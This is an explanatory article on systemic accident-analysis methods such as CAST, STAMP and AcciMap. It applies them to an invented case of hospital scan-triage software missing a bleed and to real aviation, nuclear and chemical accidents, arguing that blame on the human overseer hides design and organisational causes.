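# Systemic accident analysis of failures in automated and AI-assisted systems

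## What is systemic accident analysis, and what is it meant to correct?

Systemic accident analysis is a family of methods that explain an accident by the interaction of people, machines and organisations at all levels, from the equipment up to the regulator, rather than by one failed part or person. Researchers developed the methods for nuclear plants, ferries, aircraft and chemical works, and others have since applied them to automated vehicles, clinical software and AI agents. In accidents with these newer systems, the machine often does most of the task, and an error gets past the overseer, the person assigned to watch the system and step in when it fails. Investigators then conclude that the overseer failed to notice the error. That conclusion is often true, but advocates of systemic methods doubt that it explains much or helps anyone prevent the next accident.

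### An invented case

In this invented example, a hospital buys software that sorts head scans. Of every 1,000 scans, 50 show bleeding. The software flags 46 of these, along with 100 healthy scans. Four of the 854 unflagged scans show bleeding, so a radiologist must check them all. A six-hour evening shift brings 120 unflagged scans, which allows three minutes for each, with no breaks or other work. On average, the radiologist would see a missed bleed about once in 214 scans, or slightly more often than every second evening.

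The hospital halved its evening staff when it bought the software. Two weeks before the accident, an update caused the software to miss more on one scanner, and the supplier notified only the IT department. On the evening of the accident, the software fails to flag a bleed, the radiologist passes the scan as healthy, and nobody finds the bleed for nine hours. In its first report, the hospital writes that the radiologist failed to notice the bleed.

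That sentence is true, but a manager who acts on it will probably send the radiologist on a refresher course, and the next radiologist will face the same 120 scans, the same scanner and the same lack of information from IT.

### Why inquiries end with the overseer

Every event has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop asking why at some point. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent decades studying industrial risk, argued that finding causes after the fact depends on a pragmatic stop rule, which determines where the asking ends and often goes unstated. On his account, people trace an accident backwards until they reach something familiar and close to the event, for which they already know a remedy. Suppose a tired radiologist overlooks a bleed after managers cut staff. Investigators would tend to stop at the radiologist's lapse,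 because tiredness is a familiar reason for overlooking things, the lapse came just before the harm, and training courses exist. They would be less likely to trace the accident back to the staffing cut, because managers made it earlier and in another office, and reversing it costs money.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, linked the stop rule to the purpose of the inquiry. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she wrote that investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop once they find someone or something suitable to blame. In her reading, most reports on a set of aerospace accidents involving software stopped after blaming somebody, usually the operators, without explaining why the operators had erred.

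Even when everyone agrees on the events, the link between them stays open. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to take an approach named Rozo, then typed the letter R into the flight management system, the onboard computer that supplies navigation information. R stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the first event led to the second. Two concern the crew, who checked neither the entry nor its effect on the flight path. The other five lie further away:

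- The approach chart showed Rozo as R, while the computer used R for Romeo.
- The computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest.
- The airline had not prepared its pilots for duplicate identifiers.
- The supplier of the charts and the navigation database had not told airlines that the two differed.
- No single worldwide standard governed such databases.

She argues that, in formal logic, each of the seven fully explains the sequence, so picking one may reveal more about the investigators than about the crash.

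Practical limits have the same effect. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, has published a warning under the motto "What You Look For Is What You Find" that deadlines and resources often limit the depth of an analysis, and that many investigations look for liabilities.

Investigators can also nearly always find a broken rule. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that people practically never follow work instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. Suppose the hospital's written procedure called for five minutes per scan. The evening's 120 scans would then take ten hours of a six-hour shift, so the radiologist would break the rule every evening, but anyone would record it only on the evening of the accident. Rasmussen therefore finds it unsurprising that accident reviews often name "human error" as a determining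 factor in 70–80% of cases. Investigators judge even more harshly when they know the outcome. Once they know which scan held the bleed, they overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen the miss, which Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, define as hindsight bias.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish of the research institute Data & Society, examines who is held responsible when a system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the moral and legal blame for a system they barely controlled, and the technology's reputation survives. The paper opens with the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and develops the idea from older accidents, including the 1979 partial meltdown at the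 Three Mile Island nuclear plant. There, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that human error was chiefly to blame.

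Elish objects to treating the operators' actions as isolated events, though she does not excuse those actions, which did make the accident worse. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. The invented radiologist would be a clear example, having had no say over the software's threshold, the staffing or where the supplier's notice went.

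### From dominoes to control structures

Investigators also stop early because of how they picture accidents. In the 1930s H. W. Heinrich, an American safety engineer, pictured an accident as five falling dominoes: social environment and ancestry, fault of the person, unsafe act or condition, accident, and injury. Removing any domino stops the row from falling. Wong and Pawlicki note that every domino after the first mainly concerns the person. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, find that this focus on individual behaviour lasted until the 1960s. Heinrich's is a chain-of-events model, in which each event leads to the next until the loss occurs. Leveson grants that such models work well for failures of physical parts and for fairly simple systems.

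James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, extended the causal chain. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and violations that have immediate bad effects. Designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff introduce latent failures, which lie dormant until local circumstances trigger them. In the scan case, the missed bleed is an active failure, while the staffing cut and the misdirected notice are latent failures.

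Reason's numbers came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body whose analysts identified 387 root causes in 180 event reports from 1983 and 1984. They classed 52% of the causes as human performance problems, but by Reason's count operators had initiated only about 8% of the total, and most of the others began in maintenance or management decisions. He does not show how he arrived at 8%, but the figure matches the share that the analysts filed under "failure to follow procedures" (16% of the 52%). If that is its source, Reason made a defensible choice to count an operator's lack of knowledge or training as somebody else's failure. The 8% does not contradict the 70–80% that Rasmussen reported, because Rasmussen was counting reviews that found human error decisive, whereas Reason was counting causes by who initiated them.

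Reason's idea became famous as the Swiss cheese model. Defences stand in a row like slices of cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Wong and Pawlicki still class it as a chain-of-events model because the accident runs in a line through the slices, although that line now reaches management.

In 1997, Rasmussen replaced the linear chain of events with a hierarchy. Government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers and its staff all help to control a hazardous process at the bottom. Laws, rules and plans pass down through the levels, and reports pass back up. He also proposed that everyday practice drifts towards the limit of what is safe, because managers press for efficiency and workers look for the easiest way to do the job. Eventually an ordinary variation in the work crosses that limit. His example was the ferry *Herald of Free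 Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. His causal tree of the accident has branches for ship design, cargo handling, passenger numbers, scheduling and the crew's working patterns. The people responsible for these made their decisions at different times, each trying to save money locally, and none could see how all the decisions fitted together. The hospital that halves its evening staff because the software has taken over part of the work is making the same kind of decision.

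Leveson's 2004 theory, Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), holds that accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whether or not anything broke. The Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander were both lost even though, by her account, every component did what its designers had planned. The delay in the scan case could also have happened without the update. The software would have kept catching 92% of bleeds, as it did when the hospital bought it, the radiologist would have read scans at the pace the rota required, and a patient could still have waited nine hours.

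Systemic models differ from the older ones mainly in allowing causes to form a loop. Wong and Pawlicki give the example of front-line staff who act unsafely because managers wrote a flawed procedure, while the managers leave the procedure alone because staff under-report the trouble it causes. Neither problem comes first, so there is no sequence to interrupt by removing one cause. Someone who sees the missed bleed as a chain of events will want another barrier, perhaps a second radiologist to repeat the check. Wong and Pawlicki, who write about radiotherapy, warn that two checkers under the same time pressure can miss the same item. They think the older techniques can identify causes and improve safety, but report that analysts using them quite commonly stop at human error. They recommend the fuller systemic treatment only "where resources allow".

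Leveson's recent restatement, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), sorts causes into three levels. The lowest level covers what happened, such as an explosion. The middle level covers who and how, and one of her examples is "the operator not noticing something." The top level covers the reasons why: production pressure, poor feedback, and overreliance on protective systems. By this scheme, the hospital stopped its inquiry at the middle level.

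### Cause, contributing factor, probable cause

*Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) international standard for air accident inquiries, defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Contributing factors are those that, if absent, would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Identifying either does not imply fault. It is easier to show that something was a contributing factor than a cause. Short evening staffing counts as a contributing factor because a full staff would have improved the odds of catching this particular bleed, even though nobody can prove that they would have caught it. A contributing factor may therefore be close to the accident or far removed from it. ICAO asks investigators to list deeper systemic factors as well as immediate ones, and lets each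 country use the term "causes", "contributing factors" or both.

The United States uses a third term, probable cause. Under *49 C.F.R. § 831.4*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determines "one or more probable causes". A probable cause is thus a formal statement, and the board lists contributing factors separately. At one airport, for example, a tug driver pushed a regional jet backwards into another while a wing walker, the colleague on foot who watches for clearance, signalled to stop. The ground crew had taken off their headsets because of lightning. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pair's lack of communication and the driver's "failure to properly monitor the wing walker". It listed the lightning and the resulting lack of headsets as contributing factors.

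The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants the word "cause" removed from accident reports. According to IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), journalists often read only the paragraph with that heading, and calling an error a cause "always implies blame". Pilots have an obvious stake in this, but the authorities in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand and several other countries have also dropped the word or never used it. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, which came out of a workshop on applying aviation's methods to computer security, also prefers contributing factors to a single root cause.

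### Four measures of redirection

If systemic methods do what their advocates promise, findings should shift from the overseer to design, incentives or organisation. Call that shift redirection. It is not the same as being right, since an overseer may really have been negligent, and critics object that blame merely moves upward. Redirection can at least be observed, in four places:

1. the factors that investigators list
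2. the rank they give to each
3. the people or bodies that their recommendations address
4. what anyone changes afterwards

Suppose the hospital orders a second inquiry, and its report lists the staffing cut, the update and the misdirected notice. By the first measure, that is a large shift. But the report might still give "failure to notice" as the cause and put the rest under contributing factors, in which case anyone who reads only the headline learns nothing new.

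This was roughly the American practice for a long time. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, observes that the NTSB's probable causes have often focused narrowly on the acts just before an accident, with institutional failures listed only as contributing factors. Andy Evans, a safety consultant, writes in *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)* that the contributing factors are often the better guide to what caused an accident.

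The ranking can change, though. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to the summary in the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, the board's probable cause includes the Federal Aviation Administration's placement of a helicopter route near the runway and its failure to evaluate the risk. It also includes the tower staff's loss of situational awareness, which the board attributes to workload and capacity.

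Recommendations need a separate measure because investigators can rank staffing first and then recommend a training course. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* lists regulators, manufacturers, state and local jurisdictions and companies as possible addressees. Looking only at the addressee can mislead, because someone else may have to make the change. If investigators advise the hospital to retrain its radiologists, the letter goes to management, but the overseer still has to behave differently. If they recommend that the supplier send its notices to the radiology department, the supplier has to act.

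A recommendation is only a request. ICAO's standard requires a state that receives one to reply within ninety days, but the reply may simply give reasons for doing nothing. After the Washington collision, the NTSB issued 50 recommendations. Homendy (2026), the board's chair, told senators that the Federal Aviation Administration had been given many chances to carry out earlier recommendations and "time after time has declined". Change can also happen without a recommendation, as when a supplier quietly withdraws a faulty update before the investigators have finished.

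## How does CAST analyse a failure that an overseer missed?

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is Nancy Leveson's procedure for investigating accidents. It rests on STAMP, her theory that accidents come from inadequate control. An analyst using CAST draws a diagram of the people, machines and organisations that had some control over the hazard, then works out what each one did and why, including what the people believed and why their actions seemed sensible at the time. In the invented scan case, the analyst would record that the radiologist passed a scan with a bleed, and then have to explain why.

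### Safety as a control problem

STAMP uses terms from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. A thermostat is a controller, switching the heater on is a control action, and the temperature reading is feedback. A controller also has what Leveson calls a process model, which is its representation of the current state of the thing it controls. A thermostat's process model is one number, while a person's, which she also calls a mental model, is everything the person believes about the situation. A lamp placed next to the thermostat's thermometer raises the reading, so the heater stays off and the room gets cold even though nothing has broken.

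A safety constraint is a limit that the system must stay within, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical reactor. For the hospital, the constraint might be that no patient with bleeding in the head waits more than an hour for a diagnosis.

In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson arranges these loops in a control structure, a diagram with levels like those in Rasmussen's hierarchy. Control actions run down the levels and feedback runs back up. She counts procedures and shared values as control, as well as direct orders. Her diagrams also have a second column for the organisations that develop the equipment. Those organisations have to tell users what they assumed about its use, and they need to hear how it performs. She says Rasmussen's hierarchy covers only operations and treats engineering as an outside input. The second column matters in the scan case because the faulty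 update came from the supplier.

Wong and Pawlicki list four things that a controller needs: a goal, a way to change the system, a way to find out its state, and a reasonably accurate model of it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same conditions to AI and adds that a human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves. The radiologist had the goal and the means, since a radiologist can report a bleed on any scan, but had no way to find out how often the software now missed one.

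A wrong process model can explain a loss in which no part broke, such as that of the Mars Polar Lander, which Thomas (2018) describes in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, their touchdown sensors sent a brief signal. The software responded as designed and shut down the engines, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h. Engineers had first planned to start the software after the legs unfolded, but moved it earlier to spread the load on the processor. Tests of the sensor alone, or of the software's reaction time, would not have revealed the problem.

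### Four types of unsafe control action

Leveson sorts unsafe control actions into four types. With a few details added, the scan case has an example of each:

- A controller does not act when safety requires it. The IT department did not pass on the supplier's notice.
- A controller acts, and the action creates a hazard. The radiologist passed the scan as healthy.
- A controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. The supplier released the update before testing it on every model of scanner.
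- A controller stops an action too soon or continues it for too long. Management compared the software's results with patients' later diagnoses for three months after buying it, then stopped.

An analyst who checks every control action in the diagram against all four types will find candidates far from the accident, such as the comparison that management gave up. The types don't explain why people acted as they did, and most of the work in CAST goes into finding that out.

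### The procedure, step by step

Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's 2019 handbook, divides the procedure into five steps. Other write-ups list four or six steps for much the same work.

The analyst begins by describing the loss, setting the boundary of the analysis, and naming the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if other conditions are also bad. In the hospital case, the loss is the harm to the patient, and the hazard is a patient with an undiagnosed bleed. The analyst then lists the events without conclusions or blame. "At 19:40 the radiologist marked the scan as healthy after three minutes" would belong on that list, but "the radiologist overlooked an obvious bleed" would not. Next, the analyst examines the physical equipment and why any safeguards in it did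 not work. At this stage and later ones, the analyst also writes down any questions still unanswered.

The second step is to draw the control structure as it stood at the time. Palyok (2024), in slides on briefing company leaders after a CAST, divides the diagram into a physical level, front-line "doers" and "decision makers", and marks where actions and feedback were missing or incorrect. The hospital's diagram would have an arrow from the supplier to the IT department, but none from IT to the radiologists and none carrying patients' later diagnoses back to management.

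In the third step, the analyst examines each controller in turn, starting at the bottom. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list four headings for each: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context, and the flaws in its process model. The table below applies them to the scan case. The beliefs and most of the context are invented; a real inquiry would have to get them from interviews and records.

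| Controller | Responsibility | Contribution | Process model | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Flag scans that show bleeding | Did not flag this bleed | Scored the scan as healthy | The update changed its results on one scanner; no later diagnosis reaches it |
| Radiologist | Find bleeds among the unflagged scans | Passed the scan as healthy | Believed that the software was as accurate as ever and that this scan was healthy | Three minutes per scan, no breaks, no news of the update |
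| IT department | Install updates and handle suppliers' notices | Did not pass the notice on | Took it for a routine technical message | Nobody had the job of judging whether a notice mattered to patients |
| Department management | Provide enough staff and check that the software stays accurate | Halved the evening staff; stopped comparing results with later diagnoses | Believed that the accuracy measured at purchase would last | Received weekly figures on cost and speed, but none on missed bleeds |
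| Supplier | Test updates and warn users of changes | Released the update before testing it on every scanner; notified only IT | Believed that good average accuracy meant good accuracy on each scanner | The contract named IT as the only contact |
| Regulator | See that the software stays safe after sale | Did not require a separate test for each scanner | Believed that hospitals would report any rise in misses | Received few reports |

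Wong and Pawlicki note that analysts using CAST avoid the phrase "failure to" because it implies blame. Changing "failed to flag" to "did not flag" achieves little on its own. The table is useful mainly because it has two more columns to fill in after the contribution, and an empty column is easy to see.

The fourth step is to look for causes that cut across the structure. The handbook's headings include communication, the system for storing and sharing safety information, culture, change over time, and economics. Communication broke down at several points in the scan case because nobody had the job of getting clinical warnings to clinicians. Change over time matters too, because the software got worse on one scanner while the rota was still based on its old accuracy. On economics, management could see the savings on salaries but not the loss of accuracy. The bottom and top rows also form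 a loop. The regulator took the lack of reports as a sign that all was well, but hospitals had nothing to report because they weren't counting misses.

The last step is to make recommendations and, in the handbook's summary, to follow up on them. Each change needs a budget, a schedule and someone responsible for it, and someone has to check whether it worked. In Palyok's arrangement, the business owns the list of recommendations and the safety engineers track their status. Wong and Pawlicki consider training a relatively weak remedy and say that, before recommending it, an analyst should explain why earlier training did not work.

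### From "failed to notice" to missing feedback

Leveson repeats Rasmussen's observation that inquiries stop at operators because it is hard to trace causes back through a human being. An engineer can ask whether corrosion made a valve stick, but when a person does not notice something, that can seem like a complete explanation. In CAST, the analyst can use the process model to continue the inquiry. Wong and Pawlicki suggest asking what the decision maker believed, how they came to believe it, and what other information would have changed the decision.

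Thomas worked with General Motors on automated parking and sorted drivers' mistaken beliefs into three kinds. A driver might think the system is on when it is off, think it will brake for an obstacle when it won't, or think the path is clear when it isn't. "The driver failed to brake" could describe all three, but each needs a different remedy. The radiologist was similarly wrong about the scan, which version of the software was running, and how often it missed bleeds.

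However attentive the radiologist was, they could not have reliably noticed that the software had got worse. Suppose the affected scanner produces a third of the scans, and the update doubled the software's misses on those scans. A radiologist who worked every evening and caught every missed bleed would find about eight in an ordinary fortnight, and ten or eleven in the fortnight after the update. But chance alone would produce ten or more in roughly one ordinary fortnight out of four. A real radiologist would have even less evidence, because they have evenings off and can count only the misses they catch.

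"Failed to notice" therefore becomes a question about feedback: why did nobody have an up-to-date figure for the miss rate? The hospital could easily have kept 200 scans with known bleeds from that scanner and run them through the software after each update. This test would have shown the misses rising from about 16 to about 32 before the new version was used on patients. The radiologist might not be the right person to receive that figure. Even after the update, about 99% of the unflagged scans from that scanner were healthy, so a warning to be careful might have made little difference to a three-minute reading. A manager with the same figure could have withdrawn the update or brought in a second radiologist.

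Leveson found a similar gap in a real accident. On 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. They were warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. Leveson notes that the safety devices had all worked as designed until then.

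The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. They look responsible in hindsight, but they had no training in start-ups and expected alarms and pressure swings during them. They also thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and the control system did not display the heating rate. Like the plant's designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown no reaction, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. Managers seem to have relied on the operators to spot anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the information or training to do so.

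The same kind of analysis works when the overseer is watching automation. In 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed while landing at San Francisco. In Thomas's CAST analysis of the accident, the pilot raised the nose at low speed with the engines idling, believing that the autothrottle would "wake up" and add thrust. It would have done so in most modes, but not in the one it was in. The pilot had asked for a setting that would have taken it out of that mode, and assumed that a colleague had made the change. Thomas reports 25 recommendations, most of which the NTSB had not made. One is to make the autothrottle behave consistently across modes. More than half of the 25 concern procedures, policies and training. Thomas addresses these to the airline and Boeing, but some would still work by changing what pilots do.

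### What the analyst still has to decide

CAST has no rule that fixes the boundary of the analysis. In *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied a flood that trapped a train in Zhengzhou, China, in 2021. They included the city government and the contractors who had designed and built part of the line, and concluded that the way the flood defences were built had limited what emergency managers could do. An analysis that covered only the train driver and the control room would have missed this. But a wide analysis takes time, and most incidents in a radiotherapy clinic do little or no harm. Wong and Pawlicki therefore accept narrower analyses, and cite one that produced important insights from just two levels close to the front line. An investigator using CAST still has to choose where to stop, but marks that boundary on a diagram, where other people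 can see and dispute it.

The analyst also has to decide which controllers to include. In a partly invented example by Wong and Pawlicki, radiotherapy staff treat a patient in the wrong place while under pressure from a second urgent case. The control structure includes the ambulance crew, who brought the second patient without first coordinating with the staff. An analyst who overlooked the crew could not have shown that lack of coordination in the diagram. In the scan case, an analyst could just as easily overlook the hospital's IT department.

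Evidence of what people believed is the hardest to get. Leveson analysed Moerdijk from the Dutch Safety Board's published report, when she could no longer obtain much of the information that CAST requires, so she wrote down the questions that investigators could have asked. A team in the same European benchmarking exercise, in a summary published by the Joint Research Centre (2018), also found that using CAST raised many questions it could not answer from the accident report. The team thought these questions would have guided the investigation, which is a good reason to use CAST while witnesses are still available.

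The gaps tend to appear towards the top of the control structure. Wong and Pawlicki summarise a published CAST of another radiotherapy incident, in which staff positioned a patient using the wrong reference image. Their table lists the mistaken beliefs of the therapists and the treatment planner, but the entries for the department manager and the manufacturers are "not described". An analyst who records a manager's decision but not the reasons for it treats the manager much as the hospital's first report treated the radiologist.

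An analyst can also excuse an overseer too readily. Leveson assumes that, apart from a few individuals, nobody does something they expect to cause an accident. This is a sensible guard against hindsight, but an analyst who expects to find a reasonable explanation can usually construct one. If the radiologist had spent the evening watching football, the analyst could still enter the pressure of the rota in the table's context cell. Evidence from the time, such as the software's log of how long each scan stayed open, is a better basis for that entry than a sympathetic guess.

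### Does a learned model have a process model?

In conventional software, an engineer can often read the process model because, as Leveson notes, the program may hold it in variables. The lander's software, for example, needed some record of whether the craft had touched down, and an engineer could look up the code that set it. The scan software is a learned model. Training on a large number of scans adjusted its internal numbers until its answers matched the known diagnoses. Nobody can tell from those numbers why it scored one scan as healthy.

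Whether the scan software has a process model depends on the definition. Dobbe requires a controller to "be or contain" a model of the process, and the software arguably meets that condition because it models how images relate to bleeds. In another set of slides, Thomas (2018) gives a stricter definition, in which a process model contains the current state of the system, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that must hold among its variables, and feedback keeps the model up to date. The scan software estimates the state of one patient from one image. Its designers gave it no feedback to show that a scanner had changed or that last week's patients had turned out to have bleeds, so at best it has a process model that stopped updating when its training ended.

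An analyst can fill in the table without settling this. The analyst cannot interview the software or read a radiologist's mind, but can run experiments on the software that would not be possible with a person. For example, the analyst can run the same scan through the old and new versions, or alter one feature of the image at a time. Such tests might support a statement like "since the update, the software scores small bleeds from this scanner as healthy". This description of behaviour is more useful than saying that the software "believed" the scan was healthy, which only restates the output. The tests require the exact version that was running on the evening of the accident, so the hospital has to preserve it before the supplier installs a replacement. They do not show what the software would do with scans unlike the ones tested.

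Leveson's account of software does not fully fit learned models. She argues that software rarely fails the way a valve does. It does what its developers intended, and accidents happen because they intended the wrong thing or overlooked a situation. But nobody at the supplier intended the software to miss bleeds from one scanner, and no line of code makes it do so. Its results on that scanner followed from the developers' choice of training data, target and tests. The mistaken assumption that an analyst can document is therefore the supplier's belief that good average accuracy meant good accuracy on every scanner.

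### Starting from an earlier STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies STAMP before an accident has happened, so it covers many possible accidents, while CAST explains one that occurred. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method for people using it on real projects. Analysts identify the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out scenarios that could lead to each one.

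If the hospital had carried out an STPA when it bought the software, a CAST team would start with a control structure, a list of unsafe control actions and a record of everyone's assumptions. In theory, the STPA's scenarios should already include the accident. According to Ecosyste.ms' summary of the handbook, the STPA may have failed to prevent it because the analysts overlooked the scenario, because they found it but nobody put an effective control in place, or because the system has changed since. The remedy depends on the reason. If the STPA had assumed two radiologists every evening, for example, the staffing cut would have made it out of date, and the hospital would need a rule to reopen the analysis whenever the rota changes.

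Leveson proposes monitoring such assumptions for early warnings. At Moerdijk, a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have prompted new tests before anyone restarted the reactor. Similarly, the hospital could treat every software update as a change to something its safety depends on.

A CAST team that starts from an existing STPA diagram may repeat its omissions. If the diagram leaves out the IT department because the STPA team didn't think of it, the CAST team may not interview the person there who received the notice. Leveson says to draw the control structure as it was at the time of the loss, so the team has to check the old diagram against what was happening in the hospital that evening.

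## How does an AcciMap trace a failure up to managers and regulators?

An AcciMap is a diagram of one accident on a single page. Its rows represent levels of a system, from equipment at the bottom to government at the top, and arrows lead from the decisions and conditions on each level towards the harm. Jens Rasmussen developed it with Inge Svedung, a risk researcher at the University of Karlstad in Sweden. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) includes an AcciMap of an accident in which a truck spilled oil into a ditch connected by a stream to a town's drinking water. The slippery road, the truck's speed and the ruptured tank appear low on the map, while the staffing of road maintenance, the design rules for tanks and national transport policy appear further up.

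An analyst drawing an AcciMap looks for everyone whose ordinary decisions helped create the conditions for the failure, whether or not they made an error or broke a rule. In CAST, the analyst instead examines what each controller did and believed.

### Drift towards the edge of safety

The rows come from Rasmussen's 1997 hierarchy of control. He noted that among its levels, technology changes fastest, management more slowly, and law slowest. The supplier in the scan case can change its software in an afternoon, but Rasmussen estimated that regulators typically need six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules.

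Rasmussen pictured the drift towards unsafe practice as movement inside a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safety. Managers try to avoid economic failure and staff try to avoid overload, so both push work towards the limit of safety. He compared the small daily variations that eventually carry somebody past that limit to the random motion of gas molecules.

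People seldom notice that edge getting closer. In a system with several defences, a lapse in one has no visible effect while the others hold. A radiologist who skims the unflagged scans will rarely miss a bleed, because only about one in 214 of those scans shows one. The risk of skimming also depends on the software's miss rate, which the supplier can change without the radiologist knowing.

Rasmussen was therefore sceptical of several common remedies. If investigators remove the act that triggered an accident, a different act will very likely trigger it later. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. People also tend to use up any added safety margin. For example, if the hospital bought a viewer that let radiologists read faster, managers could respond by giving them more scans. He thought it more promising to show people where the edge of safe operation is and let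 them learn to cope near it.

### Six levels, and versions with eight or four

The standard AcciMap has six levels:

1. government policy and budgeting
2. regulatory bodies and associations
3. local government and company management, including their planning and budgeting
4. technical and operational management
5. physical processes and the activities of the people involved
6. equipment and surroundings

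*Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* (Hamim, Hasanat-E-Rabbi and colleagues, 2022) uses eight levels, adding national and international committees at the top. It examines a crash at a container depot in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where a train hit a van on a level crossing and six passengers died. The van driver had sped up although a guard was signalling to stop. The warning light did not work, walls hid the train and the van from each other, and the only barriers were bamboo poles across the tracks instead of the road. The higher levels of the map include the port authority that chose the site, the ministries that did not consider the danger of the crossing, and the Asian Railway Association, which had not followed up on its members' road and rail projects.

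Other analysts use fewer levels. Kate Branford's version, described in *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare* (Igene, Johnson and Long, 2021), has four: external, organisational, immediate events and conditions, and outcomes.

### The ten steps

Rasmussen and Svedung described the phases of the work only broadly. Later researchers wrote more detailed guidelines, and Wong and Pawlicki list the ten steps of the latest ones. In the scan case, an analyst would go through them like this:

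1. Decide on the aim and scope. The hospital wants to know why nobody found a bleed for nine hours, and it includes the supplier and the regulator.
2. Collect data, such as interviews, the rota, the supplier's contract and the software's logs.
3. Adapt the levels to the case. The standard six will do here.
4. Draw the ActorMap, a chart of everyone with some responsibility for safety, level by level.
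5. Map the flow of events from the update to the discovery of the bleed.
6. Identify the contributing factors.
7. Place each factor on the level of the person or organisation it belongs to, using the ActorMap.
8. Draw arrows from causes to effects.
9. Review and finish the diagram.
10. Ask experts in the subject to check it, perhaps a radiologist from another hospital and an engineer who knows the software.

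None of the ten steps covers recommendations, although Wong and Pawlicki assume recommendations will follow. Branford's guidelines list making recommendations as the last of nine steps.

In Rasmussen and Svedung's original procedure, the ActorMap came after the AcciMap. They combined the AcciMaps of several accidents into a general one, then extracted the ActorMap from it to decide whom to interview. Their ActorMap for transporting dangerous goods by road includes seven ministries, the trade unions and the firms that make tanks. An accident investigator who draws the ActorMap first can use it to check the AcciMap for gaps. For example, the investigator includes the hospital's IT department because it handles suppliers' notices, before anyone knows whether it did something wrong. If the finished AcciMap has no factor for the IT department, the investigator can check whether it played no part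 or whether nobody asked about it.

### The scan case on six levels

The table places eleven factors from the scan case on the six levels. The legal exemption and the board's instruction are new fictional details, and the rest were described earlier.

| Level | Contributing factor | Its arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Government | The law exempts updates to approved software from review | The regulator's lack of a test for each scanner |
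| Regulators and associations | The regulator did not require a separate test for each scanner | The supplier's early release |
| Company management | The supplier released the update before testing it on every scanner | The extra misses on one scanner |
| Company management | The hospital board told departments to recover the software's cost from salaries | The staffing cut |
| Technical and operational management | Department management halved the evening staff | The three minutes per scan |
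| Technical and operational management | Department management stopped comparing the software's results with later diagnoses | The software's miss |
| Technical and operational management | The IT department did not pass on the supplier's notice | The radiologist's miss |
| Processes and activities | The radiologist had three minutes for each unflagged scan | The radiologist's miss |
| Processes and activities | The software did not flag the scan | The radiologist's miss |
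| Processes and activities | The radiologist passed the scan as healthy | The nine-hour delay |
| Equipment and surroundings | After the update, the software missed about twice as many bleeds on one scanner | The software's miss |

A reader starts at the radiologist's miss and follows the arrows backwards. The radiologist had three minutes per scan because department management had halved the evening staff, and management did that because the board wanted the software to pay for itself. The path stops there, though an analyst could also ask whether the government had cut the hospital's budget. Rasmussen and Svedung's symbols include one for a "precondition evaluated no further", which at least shows the reader where the analyst stopped asking why.

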